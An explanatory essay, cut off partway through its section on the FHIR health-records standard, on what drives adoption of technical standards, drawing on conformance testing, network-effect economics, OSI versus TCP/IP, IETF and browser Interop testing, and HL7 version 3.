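# What makes technical standards widely adopted: conformance testing, design tools and user feedback

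## What adoption means and how a standard is tested

A technical standard is a published document of agreed requirements or methods that many parties can follow in the same way. For example, one standard fixes the dimensions of a battery, and another sets the format in which a browser requests a web page. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) uses the international standards bodies' formal definition, which adds that a standard is based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. Some standards are used in nearly every product in their field, while many others have hardly any users. Three supports may explain part of the difference: tests of whether a product meets the standard, tools that help people build to it, and an organised way to collect feedback from users. How much they explain matters to anyone planning a new standard, including one for AI safety. In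 the context of AI safety, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has asked why some standards catch on.

A standard can prescribe a result or a design. Carnahan and Phelps, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use a water pipe to show the difference. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and describes how to test it. The maker may use any material that passes the test. A design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge and diameter, so a steel pipe does not comply, however strong it is. Carnahan and Phelps recommend performance standards where possible, because a standard should not hinder innovation.

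Committees of experts write most standards, usually outside government. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) each run technical committees. Their joint committee for information technology publishes a standard only if at least 75% of the national bodies that vote approve it (ISO/IEC, 1994). The main bodies for the internet and the web are the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), respectively. Governments often use the standards these bodies produce. In the United States, OMB's *Circular A-119* (2020), a White House budget office policy, steers federal agencies towards using existing private-sector standards instead of writing their own.

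Following a standard is usually voluntary. *There Are No Standards Police* (Nottingham, 2024) takes its title from the stock reply to IETF newcomers who expect publication to bring adoption, or expect someone to punish firms that ignore a requirement. Nottingham, who works on internet standards, reckons that for every success like HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, hundreds of published standards never caught on. He thinks voluntary adoption is healthy and calls it a "proving function" because the market tests the document after the committee has finished, so the committee can use a lighter procedure and accept an occasional failure. If publication alone bound everyone, companies and governments would fight much harder over the text.

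A firm can have little choice about following a standard even when adoption is voluntary. A website has to work with the browsers people use, so its builder follows the standards that the browser makers follow. A mandate, meaning a law, purchasing rule or contract that obliges people to follow a standard, removes the choice altogether. Nottingham concedes at the end of his essay that perhaps there are standards police after all where a law accepts conformance to a widely adopted standard as evidence of compliance.

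### Uptake, conformance and effect

"Adoption" can refer to uptake, conformance or effect. Suppose a committee publishes a standard for electric coffee pots to prevent shocks and fires. Uptake is how many of the possible users say they follow the standard or build it into products, measured here by the share of makers who print its number on the box. Conformance is whether a product or organisation actually meets the requirements. A laboratory might buy twenty of the labelled pots and find that four have thinner insulation than the standard requires. Effect is whether following the standard achieves its purpose, in this case fewer shocks and fires.

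A standard can have high uptake and perfect conformance and still have no effect. Carnahan and Phelps describe a standard that covers only the electrical safety of the pot's cord and leaves out the heating element. Every maker could sign up to it and every cord could pass, but people would still get shocks from the element. Uptake is the easiest of the three to count because firms announce it themselves, but high uptake doesn't mean that products conform or that the standard has any effect.

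### From requirement to verdict

Conformance testing means checking a product against the written requirements of a standard. Gray, Goldfine and colleagues write in *Conformance Testing* that there can be no conformance testing if the standard does not specify criteria for conformance. For example, a tester cannot check whether a cord has "adequate" insulation unless the standard defines "adequate".

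*Test Assertions Guidelines Version 1.0* (2013), published by OASIS, a consortium that writes standards for data exchange, illustrates the procedure with an imaginary device called a widget. One requirement is that a medium-size widget must use exactly one AA battery encased in a battery holder. The first step is to turn this requirement into test assertions. A test assertion is a statement about the product that a tester can find true or false, with a reference to the requirement it comes from. The battery requirement contains two, one about the number of batteries and one about the holder. A single combined assertion would also work, but a failure would not show which part of the requirement the widget broke.

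The writer of an assertion may also restate the requirement in more practical terms. For example, "cuboid" becomes "has six facets, each of them rectangular", which an optical scanner can check. Each assertion has a label showing how binding it is, based on the standard's keywords MUST, SHOULD and MAY. A widget that leaks still conforms if the standard only recommends waterproofing.

Some assertions apply only under certain conditions. In the OASIS example, the battery rule applies only to medium-size widgets, defined as weighing 100 to 300 grams and measuring 5 to 15 centimetres. A test that ignored size would pass every large widget on a rule that doesn't apply to it, which would inflate the pass rate. OASIS recommends checking the size first and recording widgets of other sizes as "not qualified".

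The second step is a procedure, which testers call a test case. The tester opens the casing, counts the batteries and compares the count with the expected result. The procedure has to be detailed enough for a different tester to get the same answer. A test suite is a fixed collection of test cases, each tied to a requirement and giving a verdict.

The last step is the verdict, and *Advanced Testing Methods (ATM)* (1993), a vocabulary from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), defines three. A pass means that the outcome gives evidence of conformance to the requirement being tested. A fail mainly means that the outcome demonstrates non-conformance. The verdict is inconclusive when the tester can give neither, as with a widget whose casing does not open. The vocabulary also has a term for errors in the test itself, since a faulty test can fail a product that conforms.

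"Gives evidence" is deliberately weaker than "demonstrates", because a test suite can prove that a product does not conform but can only raise confidence that it does. One widget with two batteries is enough to prove that the product does not conform. A widget that passes every test may still have a fault in a situation that nobody thought to test. NIST's *What is this thing called Conformance?* calls this approach falsification testing.

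Testing every situation is rarely possible. NIST's *Overview of Conformance Testing* (1999) gives the example of POSIX.1, a standard for the interface between programs and operating systems. It has about 37 distinct error conditions, and one error can interfere with the detection of another, so a complete test would have to cover all 2 to the power of 37 combinations, or about 137 billion tests. Even a form with thirteen fields and three possible inputs per field allows 1,594,323 cases. Test writers therefore test only part of a standard's behaviour. In what NIST calls thorough testing, they try each option of a command individually but skip most combinations. In identification testing, they only confirm that the feature exists and does the minimum, so two products can both "pass" after very different amounts of testing. Even with these shortcuts, NIST says the test suite or testing tools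 are the most expensive part of a testing programme.

Interoperability testing is separate from conformance testing and checks whether independently built products work together. According to NIST, conformance is an essential step towards interoperability but does not guarantee it.

### From self-declaration to certification

How much a test result can be trusted depends on who vouches for it. The supplier's declaration of conformity, a written statement by the maker that the product meets the standard, offers the least assurance. The maker may run the tests itself or hire someone to do so. Carnahan and Phelps consider a declaration suitable where a faulty product would do little harm, or where there are penalties for selling one and ways of getting it off the market. People often call this "self-certification", a term ETSI asked them to stop using in 1993, arguing that certification should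 involve a third party.

At the next level, an independent laboratory does the testing, as US rules require for children's products. A test report covers only the samples the laboratory received, and the laboratory may be incompetent. Accreditation addresses the risk of incompetence through a separate body that assesses laboratories and certifiers and formally recognizes those that are competent to test or certify.

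Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product or organisation conforms to a standard. The certifier decides after reviewing the evidence, which may include a report from an accredited laboratory. Many schemes add surveillance, which means repeated checks after certification. For instance, the US Federal Communications Commission requires the private certifiers of radio transmitters to take samples from suppliers or the market, test them, and report the results each year.

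Some certificates cover a product, while others cover a management system, which is the way an organisation runs its own procedures. ISO 9001, on quality management, is a common basis for the second kind. A factory can hold such a certificate without anyone having tested what it makes. Schemes also differ in how they treat errors, and Gray and colleagues point out that a scheme need not demand a perfect score. It can publish the list of errors and let the buyer judge, or it can certify a product for two years if it has no errors and for one year if it has some, which must be corrected before renewal.

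More rigorous conformity assessment costs more, and NIST advises weighing the cost of a testing programme against the risk from products that do not conform. Such assessment gives confidence only that a product meets the standard. If a coffee-pot standard covers only the cord, for example, an accredited laboratory and a careful certifier can still approve a pot that is dangerous in other ways.

### Design tools and structured feedback

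A design tool is software, a code library, a template or a calculator that helps someone build to a standard. The coffee-pot maker could use a calculator that returns the right cord thickness for a given wattage. A programmer often uses a library that already produces messages in the required format, which saves working it out from the document. A reference implementation is a working version of the standard that counts as conformant by definition. Gray and colleagues value it most in the early stages, because it shows that the standard can be implemented and gives test-suite developers a source of expected results.

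A test suite can also serve as a design tool. NIST describes public test suites that developers run on their own software to find and correct failures, without seeking certification. Its suite for XML, a format for structured documents, held more than 2,000 test files. OASIS notes that test assertions can help even earlier, because developers can read them before there is a product to test.

Structured feedback is an organised way for a standards body to collect users' problems, answer them and use them to revise the standard. Much of this feedback comes from testing, because anyone who writes a test for every requirement soon finds the ones that contradict each other or cannot be checked. OASIS gets the best results when people write the test assertions alongside the standard, while its text can still be changed. For the period after publication, Gray and colleagues recommend a board, in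 practice drawn from the laboratories and the standards body, to resolve disputes and give technical guidance. They also describe a public register of extensions, which are features that firms have added to a standard. Some of these may move into its next version.

### When adoption pays

The economics of network effects offers a way to put these supports on one scale. A network effect is present when a product is worth more to each user the more other people use it, as with the telephone. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled a buyer who joins a network when the product's worth to that buyer alone, plus the value of the network's expected size, exceeds the price. Adapted to a firm that is considering a standard, and much simplified, the condition is:

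*v* + *e*·*n* + *s* > *c*

Here *v* is the firm's own benefit from the standard, *e* the benefit it gets from each other adopter, *n* the number of other adopters, *s* the reward for adopting or the penalty avoided, and *c* the cost. The term *s* is an addition to Katz and Shapiro's model.

If *v* = 2, *e* = 0.1, *s* = 0 and *c* = 5, a firm gains from adopting only when 0.1 × *n* exceeds 3, which requires more than 30 other adopters. The first thirty firms would adopt at a loss. If a design tool cuts the cost to 3, the threshold drops to 10.

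Design tools act on *c*. Conformance testing acts mainly on *s*, because a buyer or regulator can reward conforming firms only if it can identify them. It can also raise *e*, since other adopters are of little use to a firm if their products only claim to follow the standard. But testing also adds to *c*, so a certificate that brings a reward of 1 and costs 1 to obtain leaves the threshold unchanged at 30. Structured feedback works more slowly, lowering *c* as the committee clears up ambiguities and raising *v* as revisions bring the standard closer to what its users need.

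In Katz and Shapiro's model, the value of a network levels off as the network grows, so the formula's constant *e* overstates what late adopters add. The formula also omits expectations. Buyers in the model must act on the size they expect the network to reach, before they know its actual size. With a threshold of 30, a firm that expects 50 others to adopt will go ahead and a firm that expects 5 will wait, and either expectation can come true if enough firms share it. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether an industry can stay trapped with an inferior standard when a better one is available. They found that it cannot if all firms have the same preferences and complete information, but that it can if information is incomplete. They called this result "excess inertia". A public list of certified products might reduce that uncertainty a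 little by showing each firm what the others have already done.

For safety standards, *e* can be small. Katz and Shapiro trace network effects to direct contact between users, a larger supply of things used with the product, such as software, and better repair services. A pure safety rule need not involve any of these. Good insulation protects a coffee pot's owner whatever pots the neighbours own. Some benefit from other adopters may remain. For example, a firm loses fewer sales to cheaper rivals once they bear the same cost. But if *e* is close to zero, there is no threshold to reach. With *v* = 2 and *c* = 5, no number of other adopters makes adoption worthwhile, even with the tool that cuts the cost to 3. Adoption then requires a reward or penalty worth more than 3 without the tool, or more than 1 with it.

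## Internet and web protocols: testing against the document and testing between products

A network protocol is a set of rules by which computers exchange messages. Unlike a safety rule, it is worth almost nothing to a user who has nobody to exchange messages with. In the 1980s two families of protocols competed to connect computers from different makers. ISO began work on the official one, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), in 1977, and governments and most large computer companies came to support it. Researchers funded by the US Defense Department developed the other, known as TCP/IP after its two main parts, the Transmission Control Protocol and the Internet Protocol. OSI lost to TCP/IP despite having a far more formal testing programme and a government purchasing mandate.

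### OSI: testing against the document

IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013), Andrew Russell's history of the project, describes a seven-layer design. The lowest layer covers cables and other physical media, the fourth moves data between computers, and the seventh covers applications such as e-mail and file transfer. ISO published the overall model in 1984, and standards for the individual layers followed. The layers let separate committees work in parallel and let laboratories test one layer at a time.

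ISO/IEC 9646, published from 1991 onwards, set out how to test whether a product conforms to a protocol standard. The maker first fills in a questionnaire, called a protocol implementation conformance statement, about which of the protocol's options the product supports. The laboratory checks on paper that the standard allows this combination. It then selects the tests that fit the declared options from a test suite, called "abstract" because its notation doesn't depend on any one test machine. Finally, it turns those tests into runnable form, runs them and gives each a verdict. Since laboratories everywhere worked from the same abstract suite, a buyer in one country was supposed to be able to rely on a test report from another.

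To isolate a layer, the laboratory uses software called a lower tester, which takes the place of the computer at the other end. It sends the product valid and faulty messages and records the replies. In the distributed test method, a second program, the upper tester, sits above the layer under test and gives it commands. The remote method has no upper tester, so the laboratory works only from the far end. NIST used both methods in its testing policy for federal purchases. For OSI's file-transfer protocol, it listed the remote method for programs that answer file requests and the distributed method for programs that make them. This is probably because an answering program reacts to whatever arrives, while a requesting program needs an instruction to start.

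None of this testing involves a second maker's product, which was a serious gap given OSI's design. Telephone engineers wanted the network to set up a connection before any data moved, while computer scientists wanted each packet of data to travel separately. According to IEEE Spectrum, the two camps never resolved the dispute and agreed to include both designs as options. Two products built for different options could each pass every applicable test and still be unable to exchange a message.

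Industry and government nevertheless invested heavily in testing. European computer makers founded the Standards Promotion and Application Group in 1983, and American ones founded the Corporation for Open Systems in 1986. Both worked on test tools and services. NIST ran the US government's scheme, and its guide for federal buyers treated conformance, interoperability, performance and functional testing as separate steps in evaluating a purchase.

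### The purchasing mandate

Buyers dealt with the options by writing profiles, which list the standards and the options within them that a product must support. The US version was the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), which the Department of Commerce issued as a mandate in 1988. *GOSIP Overview*, written while the rule was in force, dates the profile's formal adoption to 15 February 1989 and its enforcement to 15 August 1990. NIST wrote in the rule that GOSIP "shall be used" whenever an agency bought networking products or services with equivalent functions.

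Agencies could obey the rule without using OSI. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported observers as saying that most of the OSI technology bought under government requirements was "simply left in its wrapping". It named no observers and gave no count, so the report is weak evidence of how much equipment went unused. But it points to a flaw in the mandate, which applied to purchases rather than use. A count of OSI products sold to agencies would have overstated how many agencies ran OSI networks.

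A federal panel reviewed the policy in 1994. The engineer and columnist Bradner (1994) noted that the panel's draft recommendations would make OSI and TCP/IP compete with each other and with private protocols such as AppleTalk for each agency's business. He added that the people who had to make networks work "have been voting with their designs for quite a while". In its final report, the panel concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs. It advised agencies to consider technical and market factors as well as a protocol's status as a standard. NIST proposed the change that September.

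The mandate ended in May 1995 with NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995). Agencies could now buy products built to any open, voluntary standard, including those of the IETF. OSI conformance testing became voluntary, but NIST "strongly encouraged" agencies to buy components that had been tested for interoperability or that demonstrably met their interoperability needs. Conformance testing had continued until the mandate ended, and NIST's *Validated Products List* (1995) still had a volume for GOSIP products in April 1995.

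### Why TCP/IP won

IEEE Spectrum puts most of the blame on how the committees worked. Each OSI standard went through four stages of drafting. Hundreds of engineers attended the meetings, where even the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply" drew complaints, and IBM's delegates skilfully steered the discussion towards the company's own interests. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI supporter, gave a talk titled "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. Delay alone would have mattered less if customers had had no alternative. For much of the 1980s many businesses had none, because the internet was a research network whose managers kept commercial traffic off its subsidised backbone until 1992.

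The price of the documents seems to have been a minor factor. Equipment makers had to buy OSI standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time, while anyone could get the TCP/IP specifications free. But buying the standards cost little compared with writing the software. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, described the choice as between something free that "you just have to load" and something more complete but expensive. He was comparing ready-made software with a more elaborate system, so his account is better evidence for the importance of free code than for that of free documents.

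The evidence for free code is stronger. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid researchers to add TCP/IP to popular operating systems, including the version of Unix from the University of California, Berkeley. A university that ran Berkeley Unix could join the network with hardly any programming, so *c* in the adoption condition was close to zero. RFC 5218, the Internet Architecture Board's review of what makes protocols succeed, also lists freely available code as a helpful factor.

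The network engineer Noel Chiappa (2013), writing on an internet history mailing list, called Russell's article largely accurate but too focused on the standards process. He gave more weight to TCP/IP's installed base (the *n* in the adoption condition), which would have put a late rival at a disadvantage even if its design were better.

TCP/IP also had a mandate. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, the ARPANET, and its contractors had to switch to TCP/IP to stay connected. They had to use the new protocol, so buying a product and leaving it unused was not enough. The ARPANET already had users, and ARPA had paid for the code, whereas under GOSIP agencies were supposed to buy products for a network that mostly did not exist yet.

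TCP/IP probably prevailed because free code and the 1983 switch gave it its first large group of users, and OSI's delays gave that group most of a decade to grow. By the time GOSIP became binding, an agency that wanted to reach other computers had good reason to run TCP/IP, whatever it had bought. Hostility to OSI among internet engineers may have contributed, but the evidence is disputed. IEEE Spectrum reports that at a 1992 meeting hundreds of them protested against a proposal to consider OSI technology for the internet's addressing, then removed the leaders who had made it. Dave Crocker (2013), then a member of the IETF's steering group, called this a gross mischaracterisation. In his view, the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of being selected, and the engineers rebelled because their leaders chose it before the community had finished evaluating it.

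### The IETF: testing between implementations

TCP/IP's developers tested their programs by connecting them to each other. Jon Postel, who edited the internet's early technical documents, described these "bake-offs" in RFC 1025 (1987), part of the Request for Comments series in which the IETF publishes. While the specifications were still changing, implementers could only judge a program by running it against other people's and then arguing about the results. Postel's scoring gave one point for opening a connection to your own program and two for opening one to someone else's. A program earned ten points for correctly handling a "kamikaze" packet, which combined as many unusual features as possible. From the late 1980s, equipment makers did similar testing in public at the Interop trade show, where they connected their products to a shared network.

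RFC 2026, the IETF's 1996 rulebook, turned the habit into a formal requirement. A document started as a Proposed Standard, usually without any implementation. To advance to Draft Standard, it needed at least two independent implementations that worked together, and enough successful experience of running them. The implementations had to come from different code bases, because products that share code also share its mistakes and will agree even where the document is ambiguous. The requirement covered every option, and any option that nobody could show working between two implementations had to be removed before the document could advance. Under such a rule, the OSI committees would have had to demonstrate both of their ways of moving packets in working products or drop one.

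RFC 6410 loosened the procedure in 2011. Few documents had advanced past the first level, so the IETF merged the two upper levels into one, called Internet Standard. This level still requires two independent, interoperating implementations, and they must now be widely deployed. The text must have no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones, and no unused features that make it much harder to implement. The IETF dropped the formal interoperability report because it considered wide use sufficient proof of interoperability.

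The two-implementation rule probably did less for adoption than its reputation suggests. It applies only after a document is published as a standard, and some protocols were in use all over the internet while still at the first level, so the higher status came after their success. Building and connecting programs early may have mattered more, and implementers have since begun doing this while a standard is still being drafted. During one meeting on HTTP/2, the second major version of the web's main protocol, an engineer put an early draft into service on twitter.com. Thirteen more drafts followed before the text was final.

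TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol that encrypts web connections, was tested in several ways during drafting. Researchers built a mathematical model of the draft and used a program called Tamarin to look for attacks on it. Some implementers also used an automated test suite from BoringSSL, Google's encryption library. Its test program can deliberately break the protocol's rules to check whether the program at the other end detects the violation, much as OSI's lower tester did.

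Trials on real connections led to a change in the TLS 1.3 standard. When browser makers tried the drafts, some connections failed even though both ends followed the draft and would have passed a conformance test against it. Certain firewalls and similar devices between the two ends inspected the opening messages, did not recognise the new pattern and blocked the connection. The device makers were at fault, but nobody could replace all of that equipment. Engineers therefore measured how often connections failed with altered versions of the opening exchange, and the working group adopted one that looks like TLS 1.2 to such devices. The client fills in a session identifier that TLS 1.3 no longer needs, and both sides send a dummy message from the older protocol, which the receiver ignores. The final standard, RFC 8446, describes this "middlebox compatibility mode" in an appendix.

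For QUIC, the protocol that carries the newest version of HTTP, Marten Seemann and Jana Iyengar built a system that regularly runs every participating client against every participating server. Ten implementations that each include a client and a server make 100 pairings per test, and the system can also drop or corrupt packets in transit. If one client fails with every server, its developer probably has a bug. If only two programs fail together, it is harder to tell which is at fault, so their developers have to check the specification. If it supports both readings, the working group has to fix it. The group dealt with more than 4,000 issues and proposed changes to QUIC, most of them before publication.

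### Browsers: a shared test suite

Browser makers test against the document, using a shared public suite called web-platform-tests, and also compare the results across products that nearly everyone already uses. A typical test is a small web page with a script that tries a feature and checks the result against the standard. For visual features, the test uses one page with the feature and another that should produce the same picture by simpler means, and software compares the images. The group that maintains the HTML standard and some W3C groups now expect any change to a requirement to come with a test.

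Every year since 2022, browser makers have picked part of this suite for a joint effort called the Interop project. A forerunner, Compat 2021, did not involve the Safari or Firefox teams. Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* (2026) lists the members as Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Igalia, a firm that works on several browsers. Anyone may propose a feature, and the members received more than 150 proposals for 2026. After looking at surveys of web developers and comments on the proposals, they combined 33 of them into 20 "focus areas".

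A feature needs good tests before it can become a focus area. JPEG XL, an image format, had few tests, so the group made it an "investigation" and will work on a test suite first. Accessibility features were also the subject of an investigation. *The success of Interop 2024!*, from WebKit, the Apple team behind Safari's engine, reports that this investigation, led by Apple, produced almost 1,500 tests in two years. The 2024 round used more than 1,000 of them, and by year's end all but two passed in the preview version of every browser.

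Interop bases each browser's score on its pass rate for the selected tests. Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2025* (2025) defines the overall score as the percentage of tests that pass in all of the major engines. This can be much lower than any single browser's score because browsers fail different tests. *Interop 2024 mid-year update* (2024), on Google's web developer site web.dev, shows that preview versions of the four browsers scored between 79 and 83 in February 2024, while the overall score was 65.

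Focus areas appear to carry equal weight, since four of the twenty make up 20% of the total score in WebKit's *Announcing Interop 2026* (2026). One new method for reading a browser's database therefore counts as much as WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in the browser. In 2022, progress on investigations also made up 10% of the score, and according to Mozilla's *Interop 2022* (2022) every browser received the same mark for that part.

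The results depend on which browser versions are counted. WebKit's *Interop 2023* (2023) has figures for the 2022 round, Mozilla's *Announcing Interop 2024* (2024) for 2023, and WebKit's *Interop 2025* for the preview versions in 2025.

| Round | Browser versions | Overall score at start | Overall score at end | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Released (probably) | 49 | 83 | WebKit |
| 2023 | Preview | 59 | 95 | Mozilla |
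| 2024 | Released | 46 | 95 | Mozilla |
| 2024 | Preview | 65 (February) | over 97 | web.dev, Mozilla |
| 2025 | Released | 25 | 95 | Mozilla |
| 2025 | Preview | 29 | 97 | WebKit |

The 2024 score of 95 is for released browsers, so it is not directly comparable with the 95 for 2023. WebKit put the final scores in released browsers at 83 to 87 for the rounds before 2024. The starting score for 2023 also varies slightly with the date. web.dev's *Interop 2023 October update* (2023) gives 62 for preview versions at the launch, while Mozilla gives 59 for the start of the year.

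The 2026 round has fifteen new areas and five from 2025. Three of the older areas had ended 2025 with between 90.8% and 92.3% of their tests passing, but some of the new ones started far lower. *Interop 2026 browser scoreboard* (2026), from the developer newsletter Bytes, reported in February that Chrome and Edge passed about 94% of the tests for an extended version of CSS's attr() function, while the other browsers passed about 11%. For container style queries, another styling feature, Firefox passed 4.7% and the other browsers passed 80% to 90%. The share of tests that pass in every browser can't be higher than the lowest browser's rate, so these two areas started at no more than about 11% and 5%.

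### Do browser makers choose tests they intend to pass?

A sceptic could object that these scores mean little, because the companies whose browsers are tested also choose what to test. The selection rules support this objection. web.dev's *Submit your proposals for Interop 2027*, published in September 2026, tells proposers to consider whether any browser maker has an outstanding objection to the feature. Igalia described the areas for 2023 as ones "which we could all reasonably imagine getting to". Microsoft (2026), itself a member, agreed with developers who find the selection opaque and promised to push for more transparency and "fewer behind-closed-doors blockers".

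The closing scores also fit the objection. In preview versions, the rounds of 2023 to 2025 all finished between 95 and about 97, although their starting scores ranged from 29 to 65. Tests drawn at random from the whole suite would be unlikely to produce such similar results. It seems more likely that the members agree each year on roughly as much work as they can finish.

But the members don't just choose tests they already pass. The 2025 round started with a quarter of its tests passing in all released browsers. Safari's preview version scored 43 at the start and 99 at the end, and WebKit says its team argued for areas it knew would need a lot of engineering. Mozilla says the 2026 areas mean more work for it than for the other browsers. Both companies have an interest in saying this, though the starting scores support them. A low starting score can also mean that another company implemented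 the features first. Microsoft notes that many of the 2025 features had first appeared in Chromium, the code base that Chrome and Edge share, and those two browsers started the year at around 80.

The objection is largely right about how the members choose tests, and this limits what the scores can show. A score of 95 means the companies did nearly all of the work they had agreed to do. It doesn't measure how consistent browsers are across the web as a whole, and it excludes features that one company blocks. The rise within a year still reflects real changes in the products, but some of those features would have reached every browser without the project, and the scores don't show how many.

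A browser can also pass the chosen tests and still behave differently from its rivals. During the 2025 round, Mozilla found this problem with CSS anchor positioning, which attaches a pop-up or menu to another element on the page. Some tests were missing, and others contradicted the standard, which usually happens when someone writes a test to match what one browser does. Mozilla's engineers reported the problems to the standards groups and delayed the feature in Firefox, rather than copy that browser's behaviour to gain points. The groups made the standards less ambiguous, and test authors improved the tests.

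In another case, browsers had no document to test against. Internet Explorer introduced CSS zoom, which enlarges part of a page, and other browsers copied it. Firefox did not, partly because nobody had specified how zoom should work, so some websites displayed badly there. In 2023 Google looked into removing zoom from its browser and found that the online version of Microsoft Excel depended on it. Google's engineers then proposed a simpler, standardised version, which W3C's CSS group accepted. Firefox added support for zoom 24 years after the feature first appeared.

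### What formal tests need in order to work

OSI's supporters had a careful test method, laboratories, a public list of tested products and a purchasing mandate, but still could not get many people to use the protocols. Formal testing and a mandate together are not enough when buyers have few working products to connect to. TCP/IP already had people to exchange messages with, and certification could not give OSI the same. The tests may have added cost and delay, but the case does not show that they did harm, because OSI had enough other problems to explain its failure and there was no version of OSI without formal testing to compare it with.

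Browser makers use equally formal tests and get far more from them, because their products and users existed before the tests did. A feature that works in only one browser is of little use to a web developer. Safari, for example, has for many years let developers style a video according to whether it is playing or paused, but WebKit says most developers don't use the feature or even know about it, since no other browser supports it. It became a focus area in 2026 after WebKit proposed it many years in a row. If the other browsers passed the tests, developers would lose their main reason to avoid it. For protocols and web features, then, formal tests seem to help most once several makers have working products and want them to behave alike. There is good evidence that such tests improve conformance, but much weaker evidence that they can create uptake where there was none.

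## Health records: why FHIR spread further than HL7 version 3

A hospital's laboratory, pharmacy and billing office often run software from different makers, and these programs need to exchange data about the same patient. Health Level Seven (HL7), a non-profit American standards body, writes standards for this. Its version 2 dates from 1987, and *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data*, a review of the field, reports that 95% of US healthcare organisations use it. HL7 has since tried twice to improve on it. Version 3 spread little outside large government programmes, while FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources, pronounced "fire") reached hospitals and apps in many countries. Because the two standards came from the same body and some of the same people, there are fewer other differences to account for than when comparing OSI with TCP/IP.

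*An explanation of HL7 version 3 in terms of HL7 version 2* (Spronk, 2011) uses a blood test to show what was wrong with version 2. The version 2 message gives the patient's details and her glucose level, 182 mg/dl, in two lines of fields separated by vertical bars. The field that names the test has three parts: a code, a description and an identifier for the list the code comes from. All three are optional, so a sender may write only "Glucose", or give a code without identifying the list. Staff who know the laboratory can work out what it means, but another hospital's software may not be able to.

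### Version 3: from a general model to a message

HL7 designed version 3 to remove this ambiguity by deriving every message from one model of health care, the Reference Information Model (RIM). The US National Library of Medicine's tutorial *Health Data Standards and Terminologies* lists the model's four main categories as entities, roles, acts and participations. In the glucose example, Eve is an entity, "patient" is her role, the measurement is an act, and a participation links her to it.

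HL7's guide to version 3 describes how a committee derives a message from this model. The committee copies the parts of the RIM it needs for one area, such as laboratory work, and narrows them. It cuts these down further to what one family of messages needs, then derives a definition that lists every element and the limits on it. A separate specification defines how to turn the definition into an XML schema, a file that software can use to check a message's structure. Each step may tighten the previous step's rules but not loosen them.

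The hospital's programmers then have to connect all this to their own database. HL7's guide divides sending a message into nine steps. The sender recasts its data as a network of RIM objects, converts the network to XML and transmits it, and the receiver does the reverse. Eve's result now takes up nearly forty lines. In return, version 3 makes the code and its list compulsory, and it can express links that version 2 can't, such as that Eve had emergency surgery because a scan had found a ruptured lung.

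Grahame Grieve, an Australian contributor to HL7, wrote in a blog post, Health Intersections' *HL7 needs a fresh look because V3 has failed* (2011), that committees had to do all the modelling for version 3 up front because later changes were so expensive. This produced models too large to implement without a big programme and highly skilled insiders. Two systems could also agree on what every item of data meant and still not support the same clinical work, which people discovered only when they tried version 3. HL7 had accepted some of this risk, writing in its guide that it might develop specifications in areas with "few actual implementations in place".

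Even successful version 3 projects could not always exchange data. Mckenzie's *FHIR HL7v3 comparison* reports that Canada, the UK and the Netherlands all built electronic prescribing on version 3, but connecting their systems would have taken a lot of conversion. Adding a single new element to a message could stop it from working with existing software. Mckenzie had earned a good living as a version 3 consultant and was working on FHIR by the time he wrote this, so he had reasons to favour either standard.

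Version 3 had funding and promises of testing and tools. Canada Health Infoway, the agency that funded the country's electronic health records, paid only for projects that used version 3. Schick reports in *Infoway justifies messaging standard policy* that the agency had $7.4 million to support the standard, including conformance testing, and planned toolkits to reduce vendors' costs. But Interfaceware, a Toronto firm that makes HL7 software, had 6,000 sites, and only one used version 3. Its product manager compared adopting the standard to learning Latin when nobody else speaks it. In the adoption condition, *c* was high and *n* was close to zero.

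Not everyone accepts that version 3 failed. Peter Humphries, in the same online discussion as Mckenzie, said that in his experience projects fail for reasons other than the standard. Readers quoted by Grieve in Health Intersections' *v3 has failed?* (2011) argued that version 3 had attempted something impossibly hard. In a companion post, Health Intersections' *HL7 can have a fresh look because v3 succeeded* (2011), Grieve pointed out that several national programmes had needed more than version 2 could offer and had made version 3 work. Still, Ringholm's *RFH (Resources for Health)* (2011), from the consultancy where Spronk worked, gives low uptake of version 3 messages as one reason HL7 set up a task force that year to consider starting again.

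### The Clinical Document Architecture

Version 3's main success was the Clinical Document Architecture (CDA), a format for documents such as discharge summaries. HL7 derived one general document model from the RIM. *Converting Health Level 7 Clinical Document Architecture (CDA) documents* explains that templates narrow this model for each type of document by making each part required, optional or forbidden. A CDA document has to be readable by people as well as by software, so a clinic can show a discharge summary on screen even if its software can't process the coded data. This makes the format useful before every system supports all of it.

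Grieve thought CDA had succeeded almost despite what it took from version 3. Many people had told him they would rather put version 2 data inside a document that looked like a web page. In his companion post, he gave version 3 more credit because CDA drew on a well-examined model and years of collected requirements.

In the United States, CDA also had a lot of public money behind it. The federal Meaningful Use programme paid hospitals and doctors to install and use certified record systems. *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?* (D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues, 2014) puts the payments at $21 billion. From 2014, the second stage required certified systems to produce documents in a consolidated version of CDA, and providers had to exchange them for 10% of the patients they passed on to other providers. CDA's US uptake is therefore evidence that money and a mandate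 can spread a complex standard, but it is much weaker evidence about whether vendors would have chosen it themselves.

### FHIR: a patient record over the web

Grieve published his alternative in August 2011 under the name Resources for Health. His covering note, *Letter to RFH Readers* (Grieve, 2011), said that a new standard should focus entirely on the web. He started from the published interface of Highrise, a business web application that people had recommended to him as simple to implement.

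FHIR divides health data into units called resources, such as Patient, Medication and Observation. An app requests them through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to ask another for data. Suppose a hospital's server holds Eve's record under the number 123. The app sends a request of the same kind that a browser sends for a web page:

`GET /Patient/123`

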